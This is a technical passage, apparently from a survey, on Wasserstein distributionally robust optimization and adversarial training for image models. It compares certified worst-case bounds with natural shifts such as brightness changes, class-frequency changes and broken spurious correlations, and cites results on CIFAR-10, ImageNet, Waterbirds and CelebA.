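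Guarantees on the trained network's loss under attack are closer to a certificate. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) bounds the adversarial loss on new data with a failure probability that falls exponentially in $n$. Robustness at radius $\epsilon$ on new data typically requires training with a larger radius. The bound is meaningful only if one of the method's parameters exceeds a quantity proportional to a covering number of the data space divided by $n$, and the covering number is extremely large for raw images.

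*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) proves two central limit theorems for the adversarial training risk, which could be used to turn a measured risk into a confidence interval. One is centred on the expected value of the sample risk, so it does not show how far that expectation is from the true risk. The other is centred on the true risk, but only after smoothing. Both concern the best classifier among all measurable functions under an extended form of the 0-1 loss, a setting the paper introduces as a toy model.

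For a single trained network, the ordinary central limit theorem applies to the surrogate values on held-out examples. If their standard deviation is 0.1, then 10,000 independent examples give a 99% margin of about 0.002, compared with 0.015 from Hoeffding's inequality. The smaller margin is approximate and can be too small when a few rare images account for most of the loss.

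## Comparing the worst-case distribution with the shift expected in deployment

The value of a certificate for a camera on the road depends on whether the expected shift lies inside the certified Wasserstein ball and how closely that shift resembles the worst case. Natural shifts, which come from changes in weather, place, sensor or population rather than from an adversary, usually differ from the worst case in size, direction and cause.

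### The worst case belongs to one network

According to the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues, Wozabal proved in 2012 that a worst-case distribution over $N$ recorded images needs at most $N+3$ points, Owhadi and Scovel lowered this limit to $N+2$, and Gao and Kleywegt lowered it to $N+1$. If the inputs are bounded and the loss is concave, $N$ points are enough.

The worst-case distribution generally differs from the shift expected in deployment, as Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2019 tutorial with a single recorded point at 0. The loss is zero up to a distance of 1 and then rises by one per unit. In an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5, the whole point can move only as far as 0.5, where the loss is still zero. Moving a quarter of its mass to 2 gives a distribution that also lies at distance 0.5 from the original, but its average loss is 0.25.

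For a test set of 10,000 images, the extra point hardly matters, so the worst case is essentially the same images, each altered by the worst-case map. Each image moves along the gradient of the network's loss, and it moves farther when the gradient is larger. Because the budget is measured in squared distance, an image whose gradient is three times as large as another's uses about 90% of the budget the two share.

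The worst-case distribution depends on the network's gradients, so a different network has a different worst case. Suppose one lane estimator's loss rises only with the brightness of the left half of the image, and another's only with the brightness of the right half. The worst case for the first estimator brightens the left half, which leaves the second estimator's loss unchanged. Perturbed images built to attack one model are therefore a poor stress test for its successor, even though both models' worst cases lie in the same Wasserstein ball.

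Fog changes an image in the same way whichever network processes it. In *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) describe such a shift as one map $T$ applied to the whole distribution, so that applying $T$ to an image drawn from the old distribution gives an image that follows the new one. Their examples include a new region or season, which requires a corrected distribution, and a change in weather, which requires the distribution conditional on that weather. For stress tests, they want distributions that are "adverse but plausible". The worst case in a Wasserstein ball is also a map applied to the data, but it depends on the network's weights and is limited only by the average distance moved. It can alter one video frame and leave the next unchanged, whereas weather does not.

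### How far natural shifts move the data

Two bounds on the order-2 Wasserstein distance are enough to judge the size of most shifts. If we can simulate a shift by altering each held-out image, the root mean square distance between the images and their altered copies is an upper bound, because pairing each image with its copy is a valid transport plan. The distance between the average image before and after the shift is a lower bound, because no transport plan can move the mean farther than the root mean square distance it moves the mass.

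For a uniform rise in brightness the two bounds coincide. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to all of them moves the image by

$$0.1\times\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx5.5,$$

ignoring values that hit the upper limit. The CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier had a Euclidean limit of 0.5, so this change is 11 times as far. In terms of the budget, it is about 123 times too expensive. A ball of radius 0.5 has room for a rise of 0.009, or about two grey levels out of 255. It also has room for a rise of 0.1 in 0.8% of the images.

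| Change to CIFAR-10 images | Order-2 distance | Multiple of a radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| every value rises by 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| one mid-grey pixel goes black in every image | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 | at most 2.8 | at most 5.5 |
| every value rises by 0.1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| share of night images rises from 10% to 30% | at least 7.4 | at least 15 |
| any change in class frequencies | infinite | infinite |

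A person would barely notice most of the changes in the upper rows. An image with a single dead pixel lies outside the ball, although few networks should fail because of it. The figures also depend on resolution. On a colour image with a million pixels, the same rise of 0.1 in every channel value moves the image an L2 distance of 173, so a certified radius from CIFAR-10 does not carry over to a vehicle's camera.

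The ball therefore excludes harmless shifts. It also contains shifts that no camera produces, such as faint patterns that follow one network's gradient pixel by pixel, and these determine the certificate. Increasing the radius to 5.5 would include the brightness change, but it would also let the adversary apply any other pattern at the same distance, and the certificate would almost certainly be vacuous.

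The usual argument for Wasserstein distance over its rivals still holds. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* compares a low-contrast photograph with the true image and with a version too dark to show much detail, using only their histograms of grey levels. The KL divergence from the photograph is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball around the photograph that includes the true image also includes the dark one. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, which sensibly places the true image closer to the photograph.

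But these are distances between grey levels, and the result is less encouraging for whole images. An average change of 30.7 out of 255 is 0.12 per value on a 0-to-1 scale, which would move a CIFAR-sized image by a Euclidean distance of at least 6.7.

### Changes in frequency

A label-preserving cost excludes any change in class frequencies. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves the underlying lemma that a transport plan with a finite average cost has zero probability of pairing examples with different labels. If 10% of the test images contain a pedestrian and 10.1% of the images in deployment do, no radius is large enough to cover the change.

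The day-night mix is different, because a night image can have the same label as a day image. Its price is finite but high. Suppose that the average brightness of every day image exceeds that of every night image by at least 0.3. Then any day image is at least $0.3\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx16.6$ from any night image. Raising the share of night images from 10% to 30% requires moving 20% of the mass across this gap. The transport cost is at least

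$$0.2\times16.6^2\approx55,$$

which is a radius of 7.4. At a radius of 0.5, the share of night images can rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. (Dusk images would close the gap and lower the price.)

If the mix of groups changes but the images within each group stay the same, reweighting the group errors gives the new error without a transport bound. Suppose a classifier has 0.5% error by day and 5.5% at night, which gives 1% overall when 10% of the images are taken at night. With 30% night images, its error is $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times5.5=2.0\%$. The Hellinger certificate of Weber and colleagues also covers this change, which has a Hellinger distance of only 0.18, but its bound is 12.3% because it has to allow for every reweighting of that size. The calculation by group uses the known change in the mix.

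One can compute a separate Wasserstein certificate for each class, or for day and night, then average the certificates, weighting each group by its expected share in deployment. The result holds for any mix of groups, provided that the distribution of images within each group stays in that group's Wasserstein ball. Each certificate needs its own term for sampling error, which can be large for a rare group.

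### A valid bound with slack

If a natural shift does lie inside the ball, the certificate holds for it whatever its direction. The slack has two parts:

$$\text{certificate}-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\big(\text{certificate}-\text{worst case}\big)+\big(\text{worst case}-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\big),$$

where $Q$ is the shifted distribution. A better $\gamma$ or a better proof can shrink the first part. The second is the price of not knowing the direction, and no amount of computation on the same ball removes it.

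In the two-point example (loss $z^2$, points at 0 and 1.414), the worst case at radius 0.2 is 1.44. Two natural shifts of the same size move both points together:

| Shift | Average loss | Gap to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| both points move by $+0.2$ | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| both points move by $-0.2$ | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The second shift lowers the loss, and the bound of 1.44 holds for it as well.

For small shifts, the gap can be estimated from the gradients. If every image moves by the same vector $\delta$, the average loss changes by about $\delta\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell]$, which is at most $\|\delta\|$ times the length of the average gradient. Under the earlier small-radius approximation, the worst-case rise for the same distance is $\|\delta\|$ times the root mean square of the gradients' lengths. Gradients that point in different directions for different images largely cancel in the average,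 but not in the root mean square. In the example, the gradients are 0 and 2.83, so the average gradient has length 1.41 and the root mean square is 2.

Computing this ratio takes only a trained network and held-out data. If it is 0.05, then to first order, adding the same small vector to every image can do at most a twentieth of the damage that the certificate allows for. The ratio does not apply to fog, which changes each image differently.

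The direction of a natural shift may also be poorly aligned with the average gradient. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any fixed vector. Natural shifts are not random, and a network can be unusually sensitive to brightness, so this figure only indicates how poor the alignment can be.

Anyone who can simulate the shift can measure the loss under it without a certificate. The certificate also bounds the loss under the other distributions within the same distance.

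### Knowing the size or knowing the direction

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse this trade-off for training. They use order-1 balls and a bounded loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For a model trained against a ball of radius $r$ around the data, they bound the excess loss in deployment, which is the model's loss there minus the lowest loss that any model could have achieved. Apart from a sampling term, the bound is

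$$L\cdot\text{dist}(P_T,\text{ball})+\Lambda_r+(J_S-J_T).$$

Here $P_T$ is the deployment distribution. The first term is the distance from $P_T$ to the ball around the source distribution, and it vanishes once $r$ is at least as large as the actual shift. $\Lambda_r$ is the gap between the worst-case loss over the ball and the ordinary loss for the model that is best on the source, and it grows with $r$. The last term compares the best achievable losses in the two environments and does not depend on the method. A larger ball therefore helps until it covers the shift, and after that it only increases $\Lambda_r$.

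The comparison method is robust satisficing. It fixes a tolerable loss $\tau$ and looks for the model with the smallest slope $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\le\tau+k\,W_1(P,\hat P_n)\quad\text{for every }P,$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the distribution of the sample. This has the same form as the linear bound from duality, $\gamma\rho$ plus the average surrogate. Training with a fixed penalty fixes the slope and lowers the intercept, and satisficing does the reverse.

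If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, DRO has the better bound. Its radius can equal that size, which makes the shift term zero, while satisficing keeps a term of $k$ times the size.

If the direction of the shift is known but its size is a guess, the penalty term favours satisficing. Li and colleagues prove that, up to sampling error, the DRO penalty exceeds the satisficing penalty by at least the gap between the worst-case loss over the ball and the loss at the guessed distribution. The same gap makes a certificate loose. When the guess is far too small, the shift term also favours satisficing. When the guess is right or too large, the shift term favours DRO, so the overall comparison is undecided.

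These comparisons are between upper bounds, so Li and colleagues also simulated a seller who stocks two products, each with an average demand of 50. Running out of the second product costs more. With a known shift size and 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing. Its advantage over ordinary training grew with the size of the shift, though not in every direction, because DRO stocks more of the second product. This helped when demand for that product rose and could hurt when demand rose for the first. In a second experiment, the direction was known and the true size was 16. When demand rose mainly for the first product, overstating the shift size made both robust methods worse than ordinary training.

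The adversary in these simulations could only shift the mean of a normal distribution. The stocking problem reduces to ordinary training over the full order-1 Wasserstein ball, for reasons given in a footnote. An adversary who can alter each image separately has far more freedom, so the gap is probably much larger for a perception network than for the stocking problem.

A small example in the paper shows that covering a shift may bring no benefit. Every data point is at $z=1$, and the loss is $|1-xz|$ for a decision $x$ between 0 and 1. For every radius below 1, robust training gives the same decision as ordinary training. Setting aside the difference between the two environments, a radius of 0.5 and an actual shift of 0.2 give a bound of 0.5 on the loss and an actual loss of 0.2.

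### Changing the cost

If the ball has the wrong shape, one remedy is to change the transport cost so that it is lower for likely shifts. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (Wu, Ning and Shi, 2025) replaces the distance $\|z-z'\|$ with $\|\Lambda(z-z')\|$, where $\Lambda$ is a matrix of weights (unrelated to the penalty $\Lambda_r$). This is the ordinary Wasserstein distance after multiplying the data by $\Lambda$. The method learns the matrix from a controller's performance and adjusts the radius so that the ball still contains the true distribution with high probability. That guarantee covers sampling error but not shifts that occur after data collection.

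For images, the distance could give a change in overall brightness 5% of its usual weight. A rise of 0.1 would then count as a distance of 0.28 instead of 5.5 and fit inside a radius of 0.5. But the adversary could also make larger brightness changes within the same radius, and the inner maximization becomes harder. The squared distance curves 400 times less in the brightness direction, so strong concavity needs a $\gamma$ 400 times larger, unless the network's loss is correspondingly flatter in that direction. The method therefore works only if the network is already insensitive to the shifts given less weight.

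Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, compare images by their features, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. The transport cost between two images is half the squared distance between their features, or infinite if their labels differ. They use features because adding colour to a greyscale image changes nearly every pixel but should leave its meaning, and ideally its features, much the same.

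Training alternates between two phases. The first uses gradient ascent to alter images so that the loss minus $\gamma$ times the feature distance increases, then adds the altered images to the training set. The second trains the network on the enlarged set. Each round starts from the images produced in the previous round, so images can move farther in total than a single round allows. Because the right $\gamma$ for an unknown shift is itself unknown, the method trains several networks with different values and, for each test image, uses the network with the most confident prediction.

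They also work out where the worst-case point lies. For large $\gamma$, the features move from $z_0$ to approximately

$$z_0+\frac1\gamma\Big(I-\frac1\gamma\nabla^2\ell(z_0)\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_0),$$

which is a regularized Newton step on the network's own loss. So the new cost changes how the adversary pays, but the direction still depends on the model. The surrogate adds about $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(2\gamma)$ to the loss. (The paper prints $1/\gamma$, which does not match its cost of half the squared distance.) For a classifier with a softmax output, this gradient is, up to sign, the difference between the final-layer weights of the correct class and the average of all classes' weights, weighted by predicted probability.

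A feature distance makes certificates much easier to compute. Every image has a feature vector, so the maximum over all feature vectors is an upper bound on the maximum over images. With a softmax output, the curvature of the loss as a function of the features is at most the largest squared length of a class's weight vector. Any $\gamma$ above that number makes the relaxed problem strongly concave, even if the layers below use ReLUs, so the surrogate is easy to compute with a provable guarantee.

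The drawback of measuring distance in feature space is that the radius has no meaning outside one network. Doubling all the features and halving the final-layer weights leaves every prediction unchanged and doubles every distance. The ball also changes during training. A statement such as "fog lies within radius 2" therefore has to be checked again for each trained network by running that network on foggy images.

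The constraint may also be too tight for realistic shifts. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) finds that it severely limits how far the altered images can differ from the originals. The paper's method adds an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, to loosen the constraint and encourage larger changes.

### Certificates for colour, hue and brightness

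Kumar and colleagues go furthest in fitting the ball to a natural shift. They choose a family of transformations with parameters $\theta$, such as changes to the intensity of each colour channel, and define the distance between two images as the smallest $\|\theta\|$ that turns one into the other. If no $\theta$ does so, the distance is infinite, so the order-1 ball contains only transformed versions of the data. Each image can have its own $\theta$ as long as the average $\|\theta\|$ stays below $\epsilon$.

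The certified model applies a random transformation from the same family to each input and then classifies the result. Its accuracy on an image is an average over these random transformations.

1. Take an image and its shifted version at distance $d$. The distributions of their randomized inputs overlap, and a concave function $\psi(d)$ bounds the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.
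2. The model's accuracies on the two images therefore differ by at most $\psi(d)$.
3. Averaging over the optimal transport plan and using the concavity of $\psi$, the accuracy on the whole dataset falls by at most $\psi(\epsilon)$.

The argument applies to any performance score between 0 and 1, including the overlap between a predicted and a true region in object detection. For the lane estimator, the score could be 1 whenever the estimate is accurate to within half a metre. The argument doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, a smooth network or an inner maximization.

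The tests used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110, a 110-layer network. Each certificate used 100,000 samples, held with 99.9% confidence and took about 25 seconds to compute.

| Shift | Randomization of the input | Largest drop in accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour balance | normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each channel's parameter | $\operatorname{erf}\big(\epsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$ | falls with $\epsilon$ |
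| colour balance | keep one channel at random | 0 | 87.1% at every radius |
| hue | rotate by a random angle from the full circle | 0 | 87.9% at every radius |
| brightness and saturation | uniform noise from 0 to $a$ on each parameter | $\min(\epsilon/a,1)$ | falls with $\epsilon$ |

The colour parameters are exponents of two, so $\epsilon=1$ allows a doubling of one channel's intensity in every image, before rescaling. This shift lowers accuracy by at most 4 points with $\sigma=10$, which Kumar and colleagues used for one of their comparisons, and by at most 47 points with $\sigma=0.8$.

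For brightness changes, measuring distance in the transformation space instead of pixel space gives a much tighter certificate. With pixel distance and normal noise of standard deviation 1, the certificate allows a drop of 99 points when brightness rises by 0.1, so it is useless. In the transformation space, the same rise on an image with mean brightness 0.5 corresponds to a parameter of about 0.26, ignoring the final rescaling. With $a=12$, the certificate allows a drop of 2.2 points.

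The two certificates that hold at every radius do so because the randomization erases the shifted property. After a random rotation through the full circle of hues, an image and its hue-shifted copy have identical distributions, so the classifier cannot distinguish them. This suits CIFAR-10 classes such as ships and frogs, but a network that must distinguish red traffic lights from green ones could not use it.

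Strong noise has a drawback for brightness too. At the middle of the range for $a=12$, the randomization reduces an image's contrast more than thirtyfold, and the network has to recognize the image at that reduced contrast.

*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, in its ICLR 2023 version, reports that certified accuracy exceeds the measured accuracy of undefended models under a shift. The undefended models faced random transformations, and Kumar and colleagues note that an adversary could have lowered their accuracy further, so the comparison if anything understates the certificate's advantage. The comparison covers only shifts within the chosen family.

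In that family, applying $\theta_1$ and then $\theta_2$ must equal applying $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The transformations meet this condition by rescaling each image to a maximum of 1. A real camera instead clips bright areas to white and rounds to whole grey levels, so an overexposed sky loses detail that no parameter restores, and the resulting image is at infinite distance from the original. Images altered by fog, rain or snow are also at infinite distance. Kumar and colleagues list weather among the harder shifts for future work, because a fixed distance function may not suit them.

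## How robustly trained models have done on natural shifts

Most experiments on natural shifts test pointwise adversarial training, and only a few test a Wasserstein objective. Robust training tends to help with noise and blur, does little for changes in brightness, and often hurts when a spurious cue in the training data stops being reliable.

Robust models usually have lower accuracy on clean images, so researchers often divide accuracy on the shifted data by clean accuracy. This can determine which method ranks first, as in the CIFAR-10 corruption results of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, given earlier as raw accuracies.

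| Training method | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.12 | 81.92 | 0.880 |
| pointwise adversarial | 90.05 | 79.89 | 0.887 |
| plain ascent with a penalty | 90.08 | 79.20 | 0.879 |
| multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 83.23 | 0.911 |
| gradient of a convex network | 91.41 | 82.77 | 0.905 |

Pointwise adversarial training does better than ordinary training on the ratio but two points worse on raw accuracy. The ratio helps show whether robust training does more than make the model slightly worse everywhere, but a vehicle's failure rate depends on raw accuracy. The last two methods, which train on a Wasserstein penalty with a better inner search, do better on both measures, by about one point on raw accuracy.

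### Corruptions and noise

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared two adversarial and six certified training methods with ordinary training. Certified training minimizes a computed upper bound on the worst loss when each input can change only within a set limit, or an approximation to that bound, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust. All eight methods limited the change to each pixel, to 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST and to 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and none used a Wasserstein objective. The network had seven layers and ReLU units.

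The MNIST networks were tested on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the digits, none of them seen in training. Every robust network kept at least 98.4% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for ordinary training, so comparing the networks by the ratio or by raw accuracy gives nearly the same result. Certified training improved on ordinary training for most corruptions, but both certified and adversarial training failed on brightness. Certified training did well on digits reduced to their outlines, while adversarial training did better on digits with a stripe across them.

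Mao and colleagues also report that certified training either helps a lot or hurts significantly, depending on the corruption, so an average over all 15 corruptions would hide these differences. The size of the training limit rarely mattered. The ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking on corrupted digits, so a better certificate is weak evidence of better performance on corruptions.

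The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Adversarial and certified training helped with blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse than ordinary training on brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues suggest that robust training protects the immediate neighbourhood of each image, and that global changes fall outside it. The sizes of the changes are consistent with this, since a brightness rise of 0.1 changes every pixel value by 25.5/255, about three times the larger limit.

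However, the CIFAR-10 gains are in the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, and clean accuracy itself fell sharply. Ordinary training reached 91.3%, while the best certified method reached 78.8% at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 54.3% at 8/255. Even if the 8/255 network lost no accuracy on corrupted images, an ordinary network that kept 60% of its clean accuracy would still classify more of them correctly. Adversarial training at 2/255 reached 88.7% clean accuracy, so its gains on noise and blur are more likely to hold in raw accuracy. Mao and colleagues think certified training often regularizes more than such corruptions require.

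Results on larger photographs are less encouraging. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of ten perturbation limits. Five of the limits were Euclidean, from 0.25 to 5, and five were on the largest pixel change, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. All 20 networks used pointwise training with three attack steps.

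On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and digital damage to images, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy was roughly the same for robust and ordinary networks. The ResNet-50 with a Euclidean limit of 5 had a clean accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary network, so it also got about a quarter fewer corrupted images right.

The difference from CIFAR-10 may be due to resolution. An ImageNet network usually takes about 150,000 values per image, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves the image by about 19 in Euclidean distance, while the largest distance allowed in training was 5.

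### Correlations that break

A spurious correlation links the label to something that does not determine it. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, 95% of the training images show water birds on water or land birds on land, and half of the test images break this pattern. The lane estimator could pick up a similar cue if the recorded vehicle drifted left mostly on roads with a hedge on the right.

Moayeri and colleagues prove, for linear regression with squared error, that robust training can encourage a model to rely on spurious cues. The adversary can concentrate its perturbation on the true signal if the model relies only on that signal, but has to spread it if the model also puts weight on the cue.

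For a linear model, the earlier closed form for an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ was $(\sigma+\epsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the root mean square error and $\|\theta\|_*$ the dual norm of the weights. With Gaussian data, the pointwise loss of Moayeri and colleagues expands to

$$\sigma^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\epsilon\,\sigma\|\theta\|_*+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,$$

which differs only in the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ on the middle term. The Wasserstein objective therefore penalizes the weights slightly more at the same radius, and their argument carries over to it.

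In a small example that shows the size of the effect, the signal and the cue each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The label is the signal plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, so the best ordinary model ignores the cue. The Wasserstein ball has order 2 and a Euclidean radius of 0.273.

| Model | Weight on signal | Weight on cue | Loss, correlation 0.8 | Loss, correlation 0 | Loss, correlation −0.8 | Worst case in the ball |
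|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| robust | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| robust, signal only | 0.86 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Robust training uses the cue because splitting a weight of 0.9 between the signal and the cue, as 0.7 and 0.2, reduces the Euclidean length of the weights from 0.9 to 0.73. The model has the lowest worst-case loss over the ball but the highest loss once the correlation disappears, because the distribution without the correlation is at least 0.65 from the training distribution, far outside the ball.

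The incentive to use the cue depends on the norm. If the adversary's limit applies to the largest change in any feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Splitting a weight of 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.2 then does not reduce this sum, and in this example the robust model ignores the cue. But if the cue has a much larger scale than the signal, a small weight on the cue has the same effect as a larger weight on the signal, so the model again has an incentive to use it. Moayeri and colleagues confirm both cases numerically.

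Their networks behaved much as the theory predicts. ImageNet-9 contains photographs with swapped backgrounds and is used to measure how much accuracy falls when the background comes from a random class instead of the right one. Nine of the ten networks trained with a Euclidean limit lost more accuracy than the ordinary network, as did five of the ten trained with a limit on the largest pixel change. The ResNet-50 with a Euclidean limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, against 9.7% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, where they retrained only the last layer, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than for ordinary training in all ten Euclidean cases and in six of the other ten.

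ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects taken in people's homes from odd angles. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the robust networks, even though the same ratio for ImageNet-C was flat. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the ratio may fall for any network with lower clean accuracy, however it was trained. For example, if accuracy on the new set were 1.1 times clean accuracy minus 45 points, a network with 76% clean accuracy would have a ratio of 0.51 and one with 56% would have a ratio of 0.30, even if neither relied on backgrounds. A fairer control would be a weaker, ordinarily trained network with the same clean accuracy as the robust one. This objection applies less to the background-swapping tests, because only the background changes.

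In another experiment, they raised one colour channel of each CIFAR-10 image by 0.25, choosing the channel mostly by class, and trained ordinary networks on the result. When the test images kept the same colour cue, networks trained with a stronger correlation between colour and class had higher accuracy under attack, and the advantage was up to four times as large as on clean images. A perception network could therefore do well under attack on held-out frames from the same roads while relying heavily on a roadside cue.

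### When perturbations help

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for conditions under which the trade-off disappears. Their model has a true feature and a spurious feature, each forming two Gaussian clusters. Its main quantities are the share of training examples in which the features agree and each feature's separability, the distance between its clusters relative to their spread. They measure accuracy on test data where the features agree in half the examples.

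To make the analysis tractable, they replace adversarial training with a proxy in which they train a linear classifier, perturb all the data against it once, then train a second classifier on the perturbed data. With a limit on the largest change, perturbation raised accuracy on the balanced data over a broad range of separabilities if the training correlation was moderate. When the correlation was extreme, it helped only if the true feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. When the spurious feature was easier to separate and the correlation was strong, perturbation reduced accuracy under both kinds of limit.

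Simulations on two-dimensional Gaussian data agreed with the theory, as did simulations of standard adversarial training, which perturbs the data at every step. The theory also fits the mixed results for the largest-change limit in the ImageNet tests. But Wang and colleagues used no real images, and they concede that separability is hard to measure on real data. Their theory explains why results might vary between experiments, but it gives little basis for predicting the result for a particular camera.

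### Waterbirds and faces with a Wasserstein objective

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) is the most direct test of a Wasserstein objective against broken correlations. It builds on Group DRO, which divides the training data into labelled groups, such as water birds on land, and minimizes the loss of the worst group. The method adds a Wasserstein ball of order infinity around each group, with a label-preserving transport cost based on the distance between features in the last hidden layer.

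The radius for a group of $n_g$ images is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. Waterbirds has 3,498 land birds on land and 56 water birds on land, so the smallest group's radius is about eight times the largest group's.

They also made the tests harder by changing the smallest group between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the training images in that group show only waterfowl and the test images only seabirds. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces where the task is to recognize blond hair. The blond men in its training set have no glasses, and those in its test set all wear them. All methods used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

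| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, changed group | CelebA | CelebA, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 62.6 | not given | 47.7 | not given |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| Group DRO with Wasserstein balls | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

(Accuracy on the changed Waterbirds is higher because that version also corrects three mislabelled species. With the same correction, the original set gives 94.1% and 95.1%.)

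Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the group weights. The balls add almost nothing when the groups stay the same, but they add two points on the changed Waterbirds and about 12 on the changed CelebA. The CelebA gain was probably measured on few faces, since all of CelebA has only 1,749 blond men and most of them don't wear glasses.

Jo and colleagues then removed the groups and trained with a single Wasserstein ball around all the data, keeping the same feature distance and training settings. The resulting model's worst-group accuracy on the changed sets stayed well below 93.7% and 72.1% at every radius they tried. They say this is because a single ball does not model changes in each group's share of the data, and a single radius cannot allow for the greater uncertainty about small groups. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but both fit the earlier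 calculation that moving mass between groups takes a large transport budget.

Their way of choosing the radius may be useful elsewhere because it needs no deployment data. They order the images of each group along a line by the similarity of their features, hold out the 20% at each end in turn, and keep the radius that gives the best accuracy on the smallest group. For the lane estimator, the ends of the line might be images of the brightest and darkest roads.

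### New places, times and populations

Many natural shifts involve no identifiable corruption or cue. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared large collections of models on newly collected test sets, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. In most cases, a model's accuracy on ordinary test data closely predicted its accuracy under the shift. On shifts like these, a method that lowers clean accuracy should be expected to lower accuracy under the shift too. The exceptions included tissue slides from new hospitals and some of the artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, where robust training has its clearest gains.

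The earlier results on CIFAR-10.1 are consistent with this. The convex-network map of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trailed ordinary training by 1.7 points on clean images and by 4.6 points on the newer test set, so the gap grew on the shifted data.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that the most common shift was a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, and that findings from other kinds of shift may not hold for it. A label-preserving ball excludes this change because some examples would need new labels.

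A mild version of this may occur when a camera is used in a new country. If the lanes there are narrower, the same distance between the vehicle and a lane marking corresponds to a different offset from the lane centre.

### What the theory promises

There is theory on the optimistic side. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, define a shift by its Wasserstein distance and prove that a model robust to input perturbations also has a controlled loss on shifted data. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, prove a related result for regression that applies directly to an estimator like the one for lane offset. For every distribution $P'$ within distance $\delta$ of the training distribution $P$,

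$$\mathcal{E}_{P'}(f)\ \le\ \mathcal{E}_{P}(f;\delta)+4\,\delta\,\|\ell\|_{\text{Lip}}.$$

The left side is the excess loss of the model $f$ under the shift, which is its loss minus the lowest loss of any function in a class of smooth functions. The first term on the right is the corresponding excess for the worst case over the ball, and $\|\ell\|_{\text{Lip}}$ is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction error. Their ball allows changes to the label, so it can include small changes in how positions relate to images.

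The numbers are discouraging for images. For absolute error in metres, the slope is 1, so a distance of 0.5 contributes 2 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. The bound on the worst-case excess also shrinks slowly with data. With $n$ examples, $d$ input dimensions and a target function of smoothness $\alpha$, it falls like $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For a CIFAR-sized image with $\alpha=1$, halving it takes $2^{6{,}147}$ times as many images. The theorem also assumes a network with a constrained Lipschitz constant, which ordinary adversarial training does not enforce.

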